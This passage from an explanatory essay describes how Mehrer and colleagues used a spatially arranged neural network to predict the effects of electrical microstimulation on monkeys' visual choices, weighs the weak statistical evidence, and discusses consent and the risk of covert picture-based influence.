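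An ordinary network can't make such predictions, because its units have no physical positions and a current affects whatever neurons are nearby. Mehrer and colleagues therefore arranged the units of each layer on a flat sheet and added a term to the training loss:

1 − Corr(r, D), where D = 1/(distance + 1)

Here r measures how similarly two units respond to pictures, and D is larger for units that are closer together. The loss falls when neighbouring units respond alike. After training, the deepest layer had patches of units that preferred particular categories, such as faces, much as IT does.

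To match this sheet to a monkey's brain, the researchers recorded the brain's responses to 4,000 generated pictures. They then moved and rotated a simulated grid of 64 electrodes across the sheet until its responses correlated best with those of the real electrodes. This matched each real electrode to a simulated one.

They simulated a current as a burst of extra activity that faded exponentially with distance. For each reliable electrode, they generated sequences of seven pictures that gradually changed the site's response. They simulated the experiment with different electrodes and sequences, and picked the combinations with the largest predicted effect on behaviour.

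In the real task, a monkey saw one picture from a sequence for 200 milliseconds, then chose which end of the sequence it more closely resembled. On half the trials, a 50-microamp current ran through one electrode for 200 milliseconds. If the current made the picture look more like one end, the monkey should have chosen that end more often. The paper doesn't give the total number of trials.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
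|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation between predicted and observed shifts | 0.58 and 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Overall shift in the intended direction | Not significant | Significant (p = 0.043) |

In the first experiment, the model partly predicted which combinations would work better, although it overestimated the effects and the average shift was not significant. The second experiment allowed electrodes to be closer together, which provided more candidate sites. It produced a significant shift, but the predictions no longer matched the differences between combinations. The second monkey couldn't take part because the signals from its implants had deteriorated.

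The correlation of 0.09 is only weak evidence against the predictions, because its reported p-value of 0.8 implies only about ten combinations, too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.5. The significant shift in the monkey's choices is weak evidence too, because Mehrer and colleagues didn't test whether randomly chosen electrodes and pictures would have shifted them just as much. They call the work a proof of principle, which seems fair. No single experiment has yet shown both accurate predictions and a reliable effect.

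Even a clear success would test the network's representation, its layout, the simulated current and the match between electrodes together. To compare two AI models this way, researchers would have to keep the other parts the same.

### Coarse currents and consent

A current affects all neurons near the electrode, whatever their roles, and makes many of them fire in an unnatural rhythm. If stimulation changes a monkey's choices, the stimulated tissue can influence them, but the brain may not normally use that tissue that way. Gaziv and colleagues call the precision of invasive methods crude. Adding electrodes helps only up to a point, because stimulating sites too close together can damage tissue. Mehrer and colleagues had to keep their sites at least 1.2 millimetres apart.

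These experiments also require brain surgery and long training for animals that can't consent, which is one reason most studies use only two or three animals. A sample that small can show that an effect is possible, but not how much it varies between animals. Choosing stimuli well reduces the number of sessions each animal needs, though a better method may also encourage researchers to run more experiments.

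Patients can describe what they experience. Mehrer and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which current through a face-selective area made a man with epilepsy see faces on whatever he was looking at. Doctors had implanted his electrodes to locate his seizures. Patients like him gain nothing medically from the extra tests, and may find it hard to refuse a team they depend on for treatment. Deliberately evoking pain or fear to study how people represent injury would be even harder to justify.

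Picture-based methods avoid surgery, and Gaziv and colleagues suggest that augmented-reality glasses could one day alter people's brain states for their benefit, using changes too subtle to notice. But the same technique could influence people who never agreed to it. The amygdala experiment showed a change in brain activity but did not show a change in mood. A separate experiment in *MindPilot* used people's own ratings to find pictures that changed how they felt. More accurate public models of the human brain could make such pictures easier to design.
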